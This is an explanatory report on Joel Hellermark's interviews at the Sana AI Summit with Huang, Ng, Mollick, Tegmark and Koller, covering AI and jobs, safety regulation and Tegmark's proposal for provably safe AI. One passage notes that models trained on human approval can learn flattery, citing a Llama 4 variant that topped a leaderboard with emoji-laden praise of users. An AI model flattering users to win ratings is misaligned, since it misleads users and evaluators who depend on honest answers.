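# Joel Hellermark's interviews with AI researchers and leaders, and the Sana AI Summit

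## Joel Hellermark, the Sana AI Summit and the people he interviewed

Joel Hellermark is the founder of Sana, a Swedish company that makes workplace AI software to search a company's documents, train its staff and carry out routine tasks. He taught himself to program. According to Workday, the American supplier of personnel and finance software that later bought Sana, he came across public programming courses from Stanford University at 13. Sana says he was 19 when he started the company in 2016. Workday (2025) announced on 16 September 2025 that it would buy Sana, and on 4 November Workday (2025) reported the purchase complete. The price was about $1.1 billion, according to Colliander (2026) in *Svenska AI-raketen Sana kopplas till Claude och Copilot*, published on the Swedish business site Realtid. Hellermark joined Workday with his company, and in March 2026 Workday (2026) gave his title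 as senior vice president and general manager of AI. On 21 May, Workday's chief executive, Aneel Bhusri, told investors that the company had named Hellermark Chief AI Officer that day (Workday, 2026, *First Quarter Fiscal 2027 Prepared Remarks*). He still held the post in October, when Dotson (2026) quoted him in *Workday makes Sana its new home for AI-driven HR and finance*.

Alongside his business, Hellermark has filmed a series of long conversations about AI, most of them tied to the Sana AI Summit, a one-day event his company has held every spring since 2023. Seven of his guests are relevant to this report. Jensen Huang runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who co-founded the online-course company Coursera and has taught machine learning to millions of people, including a young Hellermark. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, studies how AI affects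 organisations. Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Daphne Koller heads insitro, a company that uses machine learning to look for drugs. Garry Kasparov is the former world chess champion. David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, laid the foundations of quantum computing. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, also talked with Hellermark for the 2024 summit and again on stage in 2026.

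A few terms come up in nearly all of these conversations. A large language model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next; ChatGPT runs on one. An agent is an AI system that takes actions itself to pursue a goal, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. Workday's travel agent, for example, books a business trip and then files the expenses. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, normally means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, but the speakers use the term differently. Peter Welinder, then a vice president at OpenAI, suggested at the first summit that people might one day find that "we already had AGI. We just didn't know how to prompt GPT-4". Deutsch, by contrast, treats an AGI as a person with rights. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any person at nearly every intellectual task, but Hellermark has used the term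 more loosely. In Workday's March 2026 release, he called Sana "the closest thing we have to a superintelligent co‑worker". The release's examples were finding the latest version of a document and scheduling a meeting.

### The four summits

The first summit took place in Stockholm on 31 May 2023. On its page for the event, Sana gives no venue and names only three speakers: Welinder, Hellermark, and Gustav Söderström, co-president of the music service Spotify. But Sana later listed Huang and Ng as 2023 speakers too.

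The second summit, held on 15 May 2024 in Eric Ericssonhallen, a deconsecrated church in Stockholm, is much better documented, and Sana has kept the whole programme online. The technology analyst Benedict Evans opened with a talk on the state of AI. Regina Barzilay of MIT spoke on deep learning for cancer diagnosis. Max Jaderberg of the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs and Tuomas Sandholm, whose research group built the first poker programs to beat the best human players at no-limit Texas hold'em, discussed the future of science. Söderström and the heads of two consumer-technology firms discussed what the user interface for AGI might look like, and the novelist Jeanette Winterson had the last full session. The programme also included the interviews with Koller and Tegmark, titled "Daphne's thesis" and "Max's thesis", and Hellermark had his own session on building Sana's product.

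The third summit was in Stockholm on 7 May 2025, and Sana again gives no venue. Its early list of speakers includes Kasparov, Deutsch and three company founders: Sari Azout of Sublime, Roman Hölzl of the robot maker RobCo and Mati Staniszewski of the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. Mollick is not on that list, but Sana's video archive lists him under 2025 too.

The fourth summit, the first under Workday's ownership, moved to the New York Public Library and was held on 21 May 2026. Its speakers included the economist Tyler Cowen, the astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker, the essayist Anu Atluru, and the novelist Benjamín Labatut in conversation with the technology writer Jasmine Sun. Josh Bersin, who attended, also lists Mollick and Anton Osika, co-founder of the software company Lovable, in *Reflections On The Sana AI Summit In New York City*. Hellermark and Bhusri gave a talk together on AI at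 work.

Sana credits Lauren Crichton, one of its vice presidents, rather than Hellermark, with curating the summit from the beginning and researching each speaker. She also opened, moderated and closed the 2024 edition. Hellermark is the event's public face and has mainly conducted interviews, some filmed beforehand and some held on stage.

### The interviews

The recording years below come from Sana's summit pages or, where those are vague, from remarks the speakers make in passing. The release dates are those of Sana's *Strange Loop Podcast*, which brought the conversations to a wider audience.

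| Guest | Recorded | Setting | Podcast release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang | 2023, day not given | Listed under the 2023 summit; place not given | 26 June 2025, archive episode |
| Andrew Ng | 2023, probably May | Listed under the 2023 summit; place not given | 1 July 2025, archive episode |
| Daphne Koller | Before 15 May 2024 | Filmed in advance for the 2024 summit | 26 June 2025, archive episode |
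| Max Tegmark | Before 15 May 2024 | Filmed in advance for the 2024 summit | 26 June 2025, archive episode |
| Ethan Mollick | Day not given; listed under 2025 | Place not given | 6 June 2025 |
| Garry Kasparov | 2025, day not given | Speaker at the 2025 summit; place of the interview not given | 9 July 2025 |
| David Deutsch | Day not given; listed under 2025 | Deutsch's home in Oxfordshire, with Söderström as second interviewer | 3 September 2025 |

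As far as Sana's pages show, Hellermark did not interview the other well-known speakers on the summit programmes. Evans, Barzilay, Sandholm and Winterson had sessions without him in 2024, as did Cowen and Walker in 2026. Sana keeps talks, panels and interviews in one video archive, sorted only by speaker and year, so it is easy to credit Hellermark with more interviews than he held.

### The podcast and its archive episodes

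Sana's *Strange Loop Podcast* consists of ten items from June to September 2025. Eight are full episodes, and two are short previews of the conversations with Mollick and Deutsch. Podcast apps show a 2025 date for all ten, which is misleading for the Huang, Ng, Tegmark and Koller episodes. Sana released these four as "Summer Selects", its name for older recordings worth hearing again, and did not include the dates of the original conversations in their entries.

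The transcripts show that these interviews are older than their release dates suggest. In Sana's *Why AI coding is the new literacy*, Ng talks about Google's release of its PaLM 2 model and argues against a proposed six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, both from the spring of 2023. He also calculates that GPT-3.5-Turbo, which he calls OpenAI's most popular model, can generate an hour's reading for about eight cents. His estimate that AGI was decades away therefore dates from the first months of GPT-4 and does not show what he thought in July 2025. In Sana's *Leading the teams behind the world’s fastest AI*, Huang describes Hopper as Nvidia's latest generation of chips, which it no longer was when the episode came out.

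Sana's episode descriptions don't make clear when the interviews took place. The description of the Tegmark episode mentions his view of "today's AI revolution", but he was talking about the AI of early 2024. Kasparov's interview can be dated to about 2025, because he says in it that he left professional chess 20 years ago, in March 2005.

### How reliable the recordings are

Sana publishes a transcript with every episode, so the interviews are much easier to check than most talks at company events. It warns readers that the text may contain "unintentionally inaccurate or amusing errors thanks to AI". In the transcript of *Lessons from chess in an AI world*, for example, Kasparov appears to accuse a company called "DeepSick" of stealing technology, but he means DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer. At 22:56, the same transcript attributes to Kasparov a remark about how odd it is that psychology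 matters in a game with no hidden information, and attributes the answer to Hellermark. The speaker names are evidently swapped, since the answer continues directly into Kasparov's next lines.

Huang's transcript is rougher. Some of its errors won't mislead anyone. Lidars, the laser sensors on self-driving cars, become "light hours", and Huang samples his employees' emails "sarcastically", where he must have said "stochastically", meaning at random. Other errors change the sense. In the transcript, Huang says there is "a fair amount of parallel" to consider in a technology as powerful as AI, but he has just been weighing its promise against its peril, and "peril" is clearly the word he used. He also seems to want to turn all of Nvidia into "an API", an interface through which programs call one another. He almost certainly said "AI", because a few lines later he describes it noticing shifts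 in supply and demand. Ng's transcript reads much more smoothly, with hardly a false start, which suggests that somebody tidied it. Only the video is reliable for exact wording.

The chapter marks in the podcast listing are also unreliable. Those for the Huang episode stop at 13:16, though the recording lasts more than 47 minutes. They place the question of how Huang keeps up with technology in the opening seconds, but in the transcript Hellermark asks it just before the 28-minute mark. The marks probably belong to a shorter cut that began with that question. Sana's description of the episode has the same gap. It is nearly all about management, though the first half of the episode deals with neural networks, chip design and safety. For the Kasparov episode, the listing puts the geopolitics of AI at 15:10, but the subject comes up within the first minute of the transcript. Sana's event pages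 also contain errors, such as the 2026 summit's reading list, which credits Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity* to three different authors.

A more serious reservation is that Hellermark has a financial interest in how much office work AI can take over, a question he puts to several of his guests. Sana sells the kind of software its guests discuss, and it also selects the speakers and publishes the recordings. The summit and the business have become more closely linked since the sale to Workday. Bhusri told investors on the day of the New York event that it brought leading minds in AI together with "our top customers", and Workday used the event to announce two new Sana products, the travel agent and a tool for handling IT requests. Hellermark also gave a product demonstration there and told the audience that Workday was no longer really selling software: "We're selling work itself." Scott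 reports the remark in *Transcending the Software Status Quo*, an article on Workday's own site, and adds that Hellermark looks to the market for labour because it is bigger than the market for software.

The interest shows mostly in the choice of topics. Hellermark asks both Huang and Ng how a company that builds applications on top of increasingly interchangeable AI models can defend its business, a problem close to Sana's own. His tone is admiring. He tells Huang at the outset that it is an honour to learn from him, and he lets most answers stand. He does tell Kasparov that Sana used to quote him for the idea that a human with a machine beats a machine alone, and that this no longer holds in chess. Kasparov disagrees, and the exchange is one of the few in which host and guest argue a point. Sana has also given full episodes to doubters, including Kasparov, who distrusts the whole idea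 of AGI, and Deutsch, who denies that current systems are on the way to it. The interviews are good evidence of what a guest believed at the time of recording, but a much weaker test of whether the belief holds up, because Hellermark so seldom presses an objection.

There is little independent coverage. The fullest account is Olsson (2024), *Sana takes the AI discussion to an existential level*, a column in Scandinavian Mind by the magazine's founder, who attended the second summit. It also reports that Hellermark had recorded the Koller and Tegmark interviews beforehand. Olsson called the event a "branding exercise" and wondered whether it was an excuse for Hellermark to talk to his heroes, an excuse Olsson cheerfully admitted to having used himself. But he was impressed. He thought the interviews did not disappoint, found the mood equally worried and hopeful, and ranked the summit among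 the best technology events he had attended. Josh Bersin's short post on the 2026 summit lists the speakers and some of the questions they raised, including whether AI will destroy the job market, and recommends Hinton's session.

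## Jensen Huang, Andrew Ng and Ethan Mollick on work and programming

Hellermark asked Huang, Ng and Mollick, in different forms, what would be left for people to do when AI could do much of their work. None expected people to be idle. Huang and Ng answered in 2023, when most users knew AI as a chatbot, and Mollick in 2025, when companies were starting to try agents.

### Huang on working among cleverer people

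About twelve minutes into the interview, Hellermark told Huang that Sana wanted to augment researchers, for instance by letting them run thousands of experiments in parallel. He then asked what role would remain for people once AI was "orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans". According to Sana's transcript, Huang first said he didn't know. He added that he was surrounded by people far more intelligent than he was "in certain skills" and had "no trouble co-existing among them". In that sense, he was already living with superintelligence.

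The comparison leaves out important differences. Each of Huang's colleagues is better than him at something, but Hellermark was asking about a system that is better than everybody at nearly everything. Nvidia also has to pay these colleagues, can hold them responsible for bad work and can hire only so many of them, so less brilliant people always have something left to do. An AI system needs no salary, has no career to lose and can run in as many copies as there are chips for it. Huang keeps his place among the specialists because somebody has to choose between their proposals and answer for the result, but that is a chief executive's role, which few people have.

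Huang also used history to argue that when AI makes intelligence plentiful, "the value will still go to people who have deep domain expertise" and passion for their subject. He said that farming freed people from having to run after their food or be chased by it, and that machine power let small and weak people live in a world of heavy things. These examples are odd support for his conclusion, because plentiful food made skill at hunting less valuable, and machines did the same to muscle. If intelligence becomes plentiful too, experts could lose out unless they have something AI can't supply. Huang came closer to saying what that might be when Hellermark asked how a company that builds on other firms' models can defend itself. He said that somebody who has passed the bar exam still has to learn how a particular industry works, and that customers often express their problems poorly, so a supplier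 has to understand the people as well as the technology.

Huang expected some jobs to disappear and new industries to replace them, just as web design and automated advertising had appeared since he left college. His main example was prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI models, which he thought "could be the most important programming industry". Ng, interviewed the same year, thought it would be a useful skill for engineers but probably not a major job category. Ng's guess has held up better than Huang's. By 2025 Mollick reckoned that five or six classes covered what people needed to learn about using AI, and that the rest was experience.

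### Programming without a programming language

Huang traced his view of programming to 2012, when several research groups preparing for ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, wanted Nvidia's newest graphics cards and help with programming them. He concluded that neural networks were a new way to write software. A developer who can't spell out the rules for recognising a cat can train a network on examples instead. Language models then let people program without being developers. Billions of people had never learned Python or C, but now "the programming language of choice is human", so Huang could program in English and Hellermark in Swedish. Huang hoped this would narrow the digital divide, and pointed to children who were already producing programs and images by asking for them. He often made this argument in 2023. That May, he told the audience at Computex, a trade fair in Taipei, that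 everyone was now a programmer.

Ng wanted more than this. He wanted people outside the big technology companies to be able to build AI systems suited to their own data. In his 2023 interview, also on Sana's site, he compared AI with reading and writing a few hundred years ago, when many people thought it enough to listen while a priest or monk read the holy book aloud. Society became much richer once nearly everyone could read. AI, he said, still had its "high priests and priestesses", the engineers at big technology companies, and most people felt no need to build any themselves. But a corner-shop owner has data that nobody else has, and so does a high-school student doing biology experiments. Ng had made the same comparison in a TED talk in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. In the 2023 interview, Hellermark added the suggestion that anyone who understood ordinary language could now start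 building.

Mollick's experience offers some evidence on both forecasts. He says he can't code, but he had recently made several 3D games by describing them to a model. His entrepreneurship students used to finish their course with a business plan and slides, and now they have working products within a week. Just after ChatGPT's release, one student built a whole product while Mollick was still introducing ChatGPT to the class. Huang's forecast therefore came true quickly, at least for small programs. Ng's has come only half true in these examples, because the students can make software but depend on models from a few large companies to write it.

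Ng was less sure than Huang that expertise would protect people. He said earlier waves of automation had mostly affected lower-paid workers, but two studies he had read found that better-paid workers were more exposed to language models. He quoted a friend, the radiologist Curt Langlotz, who says that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't. But if one radiologist with AI can do the work of three, and hospitals then need fewer radiologists, some of those who use it will lose their jobs too. Ng said he worried about displaced workers and people "getting left behind". But when Hellermark asked what everyone would do with the time they saved, he answered that humanity had never run out of meaningful things to do.

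Ng was calm partly because he thought AGI, in roughly the usual sense, was 30 to 50 years away. He saw no clear path to several things, including a system that could learn to drive in dozens of hours, read a book and then answer many questions about it, or read a series of books and write a doctoral dissertation. Part of that list soon looked dated. By 2025 Mollick had given Google's Gemini all his academic papers and asked what themes connected them. It found two of the three themes he had spent two months working out for his tenure statement, the essay in which an academic applies for a permanent post.

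The same timeline supports Ng's case against the proposed six-month pause. He said six months would hardly matter on a 30-year journey, and that people would see any danger coming long in advance because technology advances slowly. Both points are weaker if the journey is much shorter. His remaining argument, which doesn't depend on the timeline, is that people already steer corporations and states more powerful than any individual, and democracies mostly do this well.

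### Huang on chips, feedback and the middle ground

Huang's most concrete example of AI outdoing people was Nvidia's chip design. He said the latest chips were so complex that all the company's employees together couldn't design one without AI. Engineers decide whether each part needs speed, because a delay there would hold up the whole chip, or low energy use, because the part is repeated thousands of times. AI then tries hundreds of thousands of variations. Some of the results went into Hopper, and Huang said no person had ever designed anything like them.

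Huang overstated the case when he added that only AI could find the best layout. He said himself that the possible combinations outnumber the atoms in the universe, so AI can't check them all either. It finds a good design, often a better one than engineers had. The work, which Nvidia's engineers had described in 2022, was also narrower than he made it sound. AI designed small arithmetic circuits, such as adders, and Hopper contains nearly 13,000 of them. But the example is a better answer to Hellermark's question about the role of people than Huang's remarks about clever colleagues, because it shows that people at Nvidia chose the goals and used AI to search for designs.

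Hellermark also asked whether a model could learn physics from video. Huang thought it could learn a surprising amount from text alone, since people have written down Newton's laws, and enough poetry about apples might teach it what "red" means. But a robot that has to act needs more than text. Developers already trained chatbots with human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more likely. Huang proposed "physical feedback" as the equivalent for robots. The model controls a virtual copy of the robot in Omniverse, Nvidia's simulation software, and learns from what happens to it there. Simulation would ground the model in physical truths, while human feedback would ground it in ethical ones, which is what he meant by alignment.

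The two kinds of feedback are less alike than Huang suggested. Engineers can check a simulator against the real world, but human raters can only reward what they like, so a model trained on their approval can learn to flatter as easily as it learns to be ethical. Mollick told Hellermark about a version of Meta's Llama 4 that reached the top of a public leaderboard. Its answers were full of emojis, little jokes and praise for the user, and it turned out not to be the version Meta had released.

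When Hellermark asked Huang for his most contrarian view on AI, Huang said he didn't think he had one. He said people were talking about AI with either extreme enthusiasm or extreme concern, and the truth was probably somewhere in between. That is a weak argument, since the truth needn't lie halfway between two camps. Soon afterwards he took a more definite position, that the industry should invest as much in making AI safe as in making it capable. He said the two probably received about equal resources in Nvidia's work on self-driving cars. Language models would need the same effort, he said, including guardrails to keep them to their purpose and databases of facts to reduce invented answers. Hellermark could have asked which developers of language models met this demanding standard, but he asked how Huang stayed so up to date with technology.

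### Mollick on companies that think too small

The rest of Huang's interview is about running Nvidia. He had about 40 people reporting directly to him and held no regular one-to-one meetings with them. He said that senior people didn't need career advice, and that he should tell everybody about a change of strategy at the same time. He didn't read status reports, because others had already refined them and added their own bias. Employees could email him their "top five things", which might include a good restaurant or a new baby, and he read about 100 of these emails every morning. Nvidia had no five-year or even one-year plan.

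Mollick thinks AI will force most companies to change how they work. In Sana's *How to build an AI-first organization*, he dates the first organisation chart to 1855, when the New York and Erie Railroad had to coordinate its trains by telegraph. Companies still use such charts, which assume that all intelligence is human and that a manager can supervise five to seven people. Neither assumption still holds. But Mollick said companies have got out of the habit of inventing new ways to organise themselves and leave it to consultants and software suppliers.

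Mollick's main complaint was that companies use AI just to cut costs. For example, a firm that finds AI makes customer service 25% more efficient dismisses 25% of the staff. He thought this was a mistake because only the staff know the work well enough to find out where AI helps, and they will hide what they find if they could lose their jobs over it. He also thought companies were unwise to shrink just before a large rise in productivity. A local brewer who got steam power in the early 1800s could fire most of the workers and earn more on each barrel or, like Guinness, hire more people and sell beer around the world.

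The first reason is more convincing. Guinness was chosen with hindsight, and there wasn't enough demand in the world for every local brewer to do the same. A company can expand only if customers want more of what it makes, and for some kinds of office work, such as processing expenses, they may not. Mollick's point about secrecy applies to any company. He said staff have seven or eight reasons to hide their use of AI. For example, some enjoy looking like geniuses, and some are working much less and see no reason to give the time back.

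He therefore suggested that companies rely on "leadership, lab, and crowd". Leaders have to say what jobs will look like and whether anyone will be dismissed. The crowd, meaning all the staff, gets access to the tools and a reason to share what works. The lab then tests the best ideas and turns them into products. Typically only 20–30% of employees use the company's own AI system, Mollick said, but 1–2% are brilliant with it, and they should run the lab. One company he had talked to gave $10,000 in cash every week to whoever had best automated their own job. At another, a team that wanted to hire someone first had to spend two hours trying to do the job with AI. He opposed setting numerical targets early because they "always end up falling into cost savings".

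Hellermark asked whether companies should also appoint a chief AI officer. Mollick was doubtful because he thought nobody could have much more experience with the new systems than anyone else, though he acknowledged that Hellermark's own team had started earlier than most. About a year later, Hellermark became chief AI officer at Workday.

The studies Mollick cited had mixed results. He and his colleagues studied 776 people at the consumer-goods company Procter & Gamble, who worked on real tasks alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Individuals with AI did as well as pairs without it, and pairs with AI were the most likely to have outstanding ideas. With AI, technical staff and marketers also no longer proposed only solutions from their own fields. In an earlier experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, the weakest consultants gained most from AI. But on about 80% of the tasks, consultants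 who added their own ideas only made the AI's answer worse, so it isn't clear that they had become better consultants. In a study of small businesses in Kenya, by contrast, AI advice raised the profits of entrepreneurs who were already doing well, but struggling entrepreneurs did worse.

Mollick himself concluded that real experts benefit most from AI. They can hand over what they are bad at, and they can spot what is wrong with a memo that a beginner would think was fine. He therefore worried most about how people would become experts. Juniors in banks and law firms learn by doing repetitive work while a senior colleague corrects them. Now they hand in AI's work because it is better than theirs, and managers give the work straight to AI because it is better than an intern. If this continues, nobody will develop the expertise that everyone needs. Mollick thought firms would have to teach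 it deliberately, as sports coaches do, with repeated practice and correction.

Much of this was already familiar to Mollick's readers. His 2024 book *Co-Intelligence* discusses the worry about training beginners and the "jagged frontier", his term for the way AI does some hard tasks well and fails at others that look easy. He and his co-authors had published the Procter & Gamble results earlier in 2025. Most of what he added for Hellermark was practical advice, especially on how to get employees to share what they had learned.

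### Hellermark's polymaths and Cowen's warning

Hellermark's own answer to the question he put to his guests is that AI will favour polymaths, people who are good at many things. In 2023 he spoke to Ng about "this polymath in your pocket", and he discussed a "polymath Renaissance" on The Stack Overflow Podcast's *The AI assistant trained on your company's data*, when Sana was still mainly a learning platform. By the New York summit in May 2026, he was using the word for employees instead of AI. In its account of his session with Bhusri, Sana quotes him as saying "This is the era of the polymath", a line from the talk he gave before Bhusri joined him. In *How work gets done while you sleep*, a transcript of Bhusri and Hellermark, he announces "the return of the polymath". His role models were small teams with mixed skills, such as the one that built the first Macintosh and the researchers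 at Xerox PARC in the 1970s.

In the same talk he described five levels of autonomy at work. At the first, people pass requests to one another through dozens of programs. At the second, AI "co-pilots" suggest drafts. At the third, agents do the work and ask people when necessary. At the fourth, they act alone within the company's policies, and at the fifth, they run and improve whole processes. Hellermark expected the last step to take a long time, and compared it with self-driving cars, which needed a person on board for years.

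In Hellermark's demonstration, each approval could remove the need for a later one. The Sana software had drawn up five job openings in Singapore and scheduled 38 first interviews. When he approved a job offer, Sana asked whether it should handle such offers itself next time, and he said yes. He did the same with a request to give a new sales manager access to a program. He also approved an offer that Sana had flagged because the salary was outside the normal range, and joked about it. Workday has since presented his view under the heading "Humans will stay in the loop", but there too he says that people will approve "bodies of work" instead of individual tasks. Somebody who approves work in bulk looks less closely at each part, and needs the kind of judgement that Mollick fears juniors will no longer acquire.

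Bhusri was more cautious about relying on AI alone. AI reasons well, he told the audience, but a company can't run a payroll that is right only 90% of the time, so it still needs conventional software that follows exact rules. He thought the future lay in combining the two. In October 2026 Workday made Sana the default home screen for all its users, Samuels (2026) reported in *Workday puts agentic AI front and center*. At the company's conference in Las Vegas, Bhusri said that jobs would change, "no question about it", and urged people to embrace it.

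Hellermark's picture of small, gifted teams is hard to reconcile with Mollick's advice to grow, and with his own remark on the same stage that the market for labour is much bigger than the market for software. If Workday sells work, its customers will be buying some of the work they used to pay employees to do. The polymath is a good description of the people who keep their jobs, but Hellermark didn't say how many people that would be.

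The economist Tyler Cowen, also speaking at the New York summit, warned that people and companies have more trouble learning to work with AI as it gets more intelligent, according to Sana's record of the day. Bhusri had promised in October that users would "simply ask" for what they needed. Asking may well get easier while related work, such as deciding what to delegate and checking the result, gets harder. In 2025, Mollick described a case in which a team could go from an idea to a working prototype in 25 minutes, but the company then had 45 great prototypes and no capacity to manufacture them.

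Cowen did not think this would end in mass unemployment. According to Fortune (2026), he said in his keynote that AI would instead "change most jobs". He had argued in an earlier interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that no single factor, including intelligence, would produce "breakaway economic growth". Hellermark also interviewed Cowen, in Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, though he generally did not interview the well-known summit speakers outside the seven guests and Hinton. In that interview, Cowen also said that slow adoption might limit the effects of AI more than any lack of intelligence.

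### What had happened by late 2026

AI's ability to do paid work has improved much faster than Ng's timeline would suggest. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for the next-best models in its table. Mollick's 2025 claim that top experts still beat AI in their own fields may hold, since the index compares agents with a working professional and not with the top 2%. Huang's point about customers who can't express their problems also holds, because freelance projects come with a description of what the client wants. Somebody has therefore already done part of the work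 he thought would stay valuable.

The effect on employment is harder to tell. *1m+ missing jobs*, published by Axios in November 2026, describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. This fits the studies Ng cited, which found better-paid workers more exposed. It is also consistent with Cowen's view, since he ruled out mass unemployment but not a decline in some kinds of work. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which is roughly what one would expect if Mollick is right about interns. But it names AI only as a possible cause, and a comparison with the years before the pandemic also includes the effects of everything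 else that has changed since, such as higher interest rates and the end of the 2021 hiring boom.

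## Max Tegmark on safety standards and provable AI, and Daphne Koller on medicine

Huang and Ng each spent a few minutes on the dangers of AI, while Tegmark returned to them throughout his 45-minute interview. He and Hellermark recorded it in his office at MIT in April 2024, according to Lifeboat's *Creating superhuman AI*. Tegmark proposed that governments treat AI like medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before anyone can sell them. He also wanted researchers to turn the most important AI systems into ordinary programs and prove mathematically that these do what they should.

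### Safety standards before sale

In the transcript, Sana's *What we can’t ignore in the AI revolution*, Tegmark begins by supposing that AstraZeneca announced a miracle cure for cancer and wanted to sell it tomorrow. The authorities would ask for the clinical trial and, if there wasn't one, tell the company to come back later. That gives everybody time, and it makes the company responsible for finding out how many patients will get which side effect. The same goes for aircraft and cars. Tegmark said AI was the exception, because the United States had "basically no regulation" and a company could release GPT-5 the next day.

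He then responded to the worry that standards would deprive the world of AI's benefits. He estimated that 99% of the things people told him they were excited about were harmless and didn't involve building smarter-than-human AI that nobody knows how to control, so standards would slow down only the other 1%. People could enjoy better medicine and education in the meantime, and he didn't mind if the rest took longer. Humanity could flourish for billions of years, so he saw no point in risking everything to get there a year sooner.

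The 99% figure is an impression from conversations, and it counts what people want, not the systems that provide it. People may want a patient tutor and a fast programmer for different reasons, but the same general model can be both. Its abilities are also hard to sort into safe and dangerous ones. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) warns that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software. In the same project, Anthropic's model Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and fixing them made the software safer. A regulator can't allow this skill for defenders and deny it to attackers if both use the same model.

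Drug law offers a partial answer. Some medicines are available only on prescription, and a company could likewise release a model only to users it has vetted. Everyone else would have to wait, including many who wanted it for something harmless. The delay may well be worth it, but it is still a choice between safety and quick benefits, and Tegmark had said it was a common misconception that people face such a choice.

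### Koller on finding drugs

Tegmark's 99% looks most plausible in medicine. In Sana's *How machine learning could save millions of lives*, Koller explains that insitro runs laboratory experiments and trains models on the results. Published biological data come from experiments that differ in small ways, and a model easily treats those differences as biological. So insitro produces large amounts of data itself, and had found only seven or eight outside collections worth cleaning up. The company uses its models to look for genes that a drug could act on, and for the patients most likely to respond, so that trials can be smaller. In one project, it first trained a model to reproduce a pathologist's scores for tissue images. When it dropped the scores and let the model look for any pattern, the model found quite different ones that might be just as valuable. Nobody could confirm these by eye,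 so insitro checks whether such findings recur in other groups of patients and agree with other kinds of data.

About 90% of the drugs that enter clinical trials fail, and Koller thought it would take "well over a decade" for AI to make a dramatic difference, partly because trials for a slow disease such as Alzheimer's have to wait for it to progress. A shortage of data, not computing power, held insitro back. She wanted something like UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 15 years, but with many more people and a smaller share of European descent. When Hellermark asked whether biology would end up as just a machine-learning problem, she said no, because biologists have to invent ways of measuring cells before a model has anything to learn from. She also complained of "tech hubris" among engineers who expect AI to solve everything. In June 2026 she argued that designing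 a protein with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, does not make it a drug, because for most diseases nobody knows where to intervene (*insitro Founder and CEO Daphne Koller at Semafor Tech*, 2026). If she is right, strict standards for the most powerful general models would delay new medicines very little.

### American rules since 2024

Tegmark's remark about American law was nearly true when he made it. An October 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests of their largest models to the government, but they didn't need permission to release those models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August without needing permission.

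By September 2026, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills on AI (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan presented a House draft that would suspend state laws on AI development for three years. It would also require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind (Tech Times, 2026, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*). *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) quotes a safety group that thought this was far too little. A later draft by Senate negotiators went further. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

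The power to block a model comes closest to what Tegmark wanted. But a drug company has to make the case for a drug before selling it, whereas a power to block could leave officials to discover the danger themselves. The country still had no federal standard in December. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks November's midterm elections could bring one but won't end the patchwork of existing rules. California, for example, passed a law in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It does not require approval before a release, which was Tegmark's main demand.

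### From a trained network to a proof

A clinical trial shows how often a side effect occurs. It is much less useful against an accident that can happen only once, such as losing control of a superintelligent system. Tegmark's technical proposal therefore requires a proof.

First, a neural network learns the task, since nothing else learns as well. Researchers then work out which algorithm the network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, for example in Python. This is an ambitious goal for mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a trained network computes inside. Next, an AI writes a proof that the code meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program must and must not do. Finally, a short program checks the proof. The code and the proof may both be too long to read, but Tegmark says people need to understand only the checker, which "can be 300 lines of Python".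 He and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had written the year before that people also need to understand the specification.

Tegmark compared the second step to how a child who can catch a tennis ball later learns that it flies in a parabola. Engineers can program the formula into a rocket. Hellermark objected that somebody catching a ball uses a simple rule of thumb and doesn't solve an equation, and he asked whether a network would do the same. Tegmark answered that his group's software finds several formulas and plots each one's complexity against its inaccuracy. The simplest is the parabola, and more complicated ones are more precise.

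Checking a formal proof is easier than finding one. Every step has to follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a checker only needs to read through the proof once, and a proof twice as long takes about twice as long to check. The number of candidates to search, however, grows exponentially with the proof's length. If each step offered only two choices, a 40-step proof would be one of 2⁴⁰ candidates, or about a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, point out that it helps to divide the problem, since two separate 20-step proofs leave only about two million candidates to search. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because it doesn't matter if they produce nonsense, as the checker rejects it and the model has to try again.

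This part of the proposal has done very well. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the 13-million-line proof in 11 days. Mathematicians had needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof.

### What the test on "about 60" algorithms found

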